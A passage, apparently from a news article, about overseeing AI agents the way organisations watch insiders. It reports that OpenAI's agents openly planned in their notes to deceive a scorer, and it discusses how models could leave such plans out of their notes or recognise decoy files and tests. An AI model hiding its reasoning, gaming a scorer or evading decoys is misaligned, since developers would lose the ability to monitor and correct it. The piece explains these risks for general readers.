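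Monitoring for insiders usually means looking for unusual behaviour, such as an accountant who copies engineering files at night, but an agent in a hacking test has orders to behave like an intruder. Irregular also notes that organisations design most of their defences to protect themselves. Few tools protect outsiders from a skilled automated attacker inside someone else's network, and most of the victims in these incidents were outsiders.

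In some respects a model is easier to manage than an employee. A developer can run the same situation a thousand times, stop every copy it controls, and read the notes in which the model works out what to do. OpenAI reports that its agents were highly explicit in those notes about trying to deceive the scorer. Reading the notes could stop being an advantage if models learned to leave such plans out.

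OpenAI is also adding decoys to its network that set off an alarm when an agent touches them. Companies have long used fake passwords and files to catch dishonest employees. But a decoy works only on someone who thinks it is real, and a model that is good at recognising tests might recognise a decoy too.
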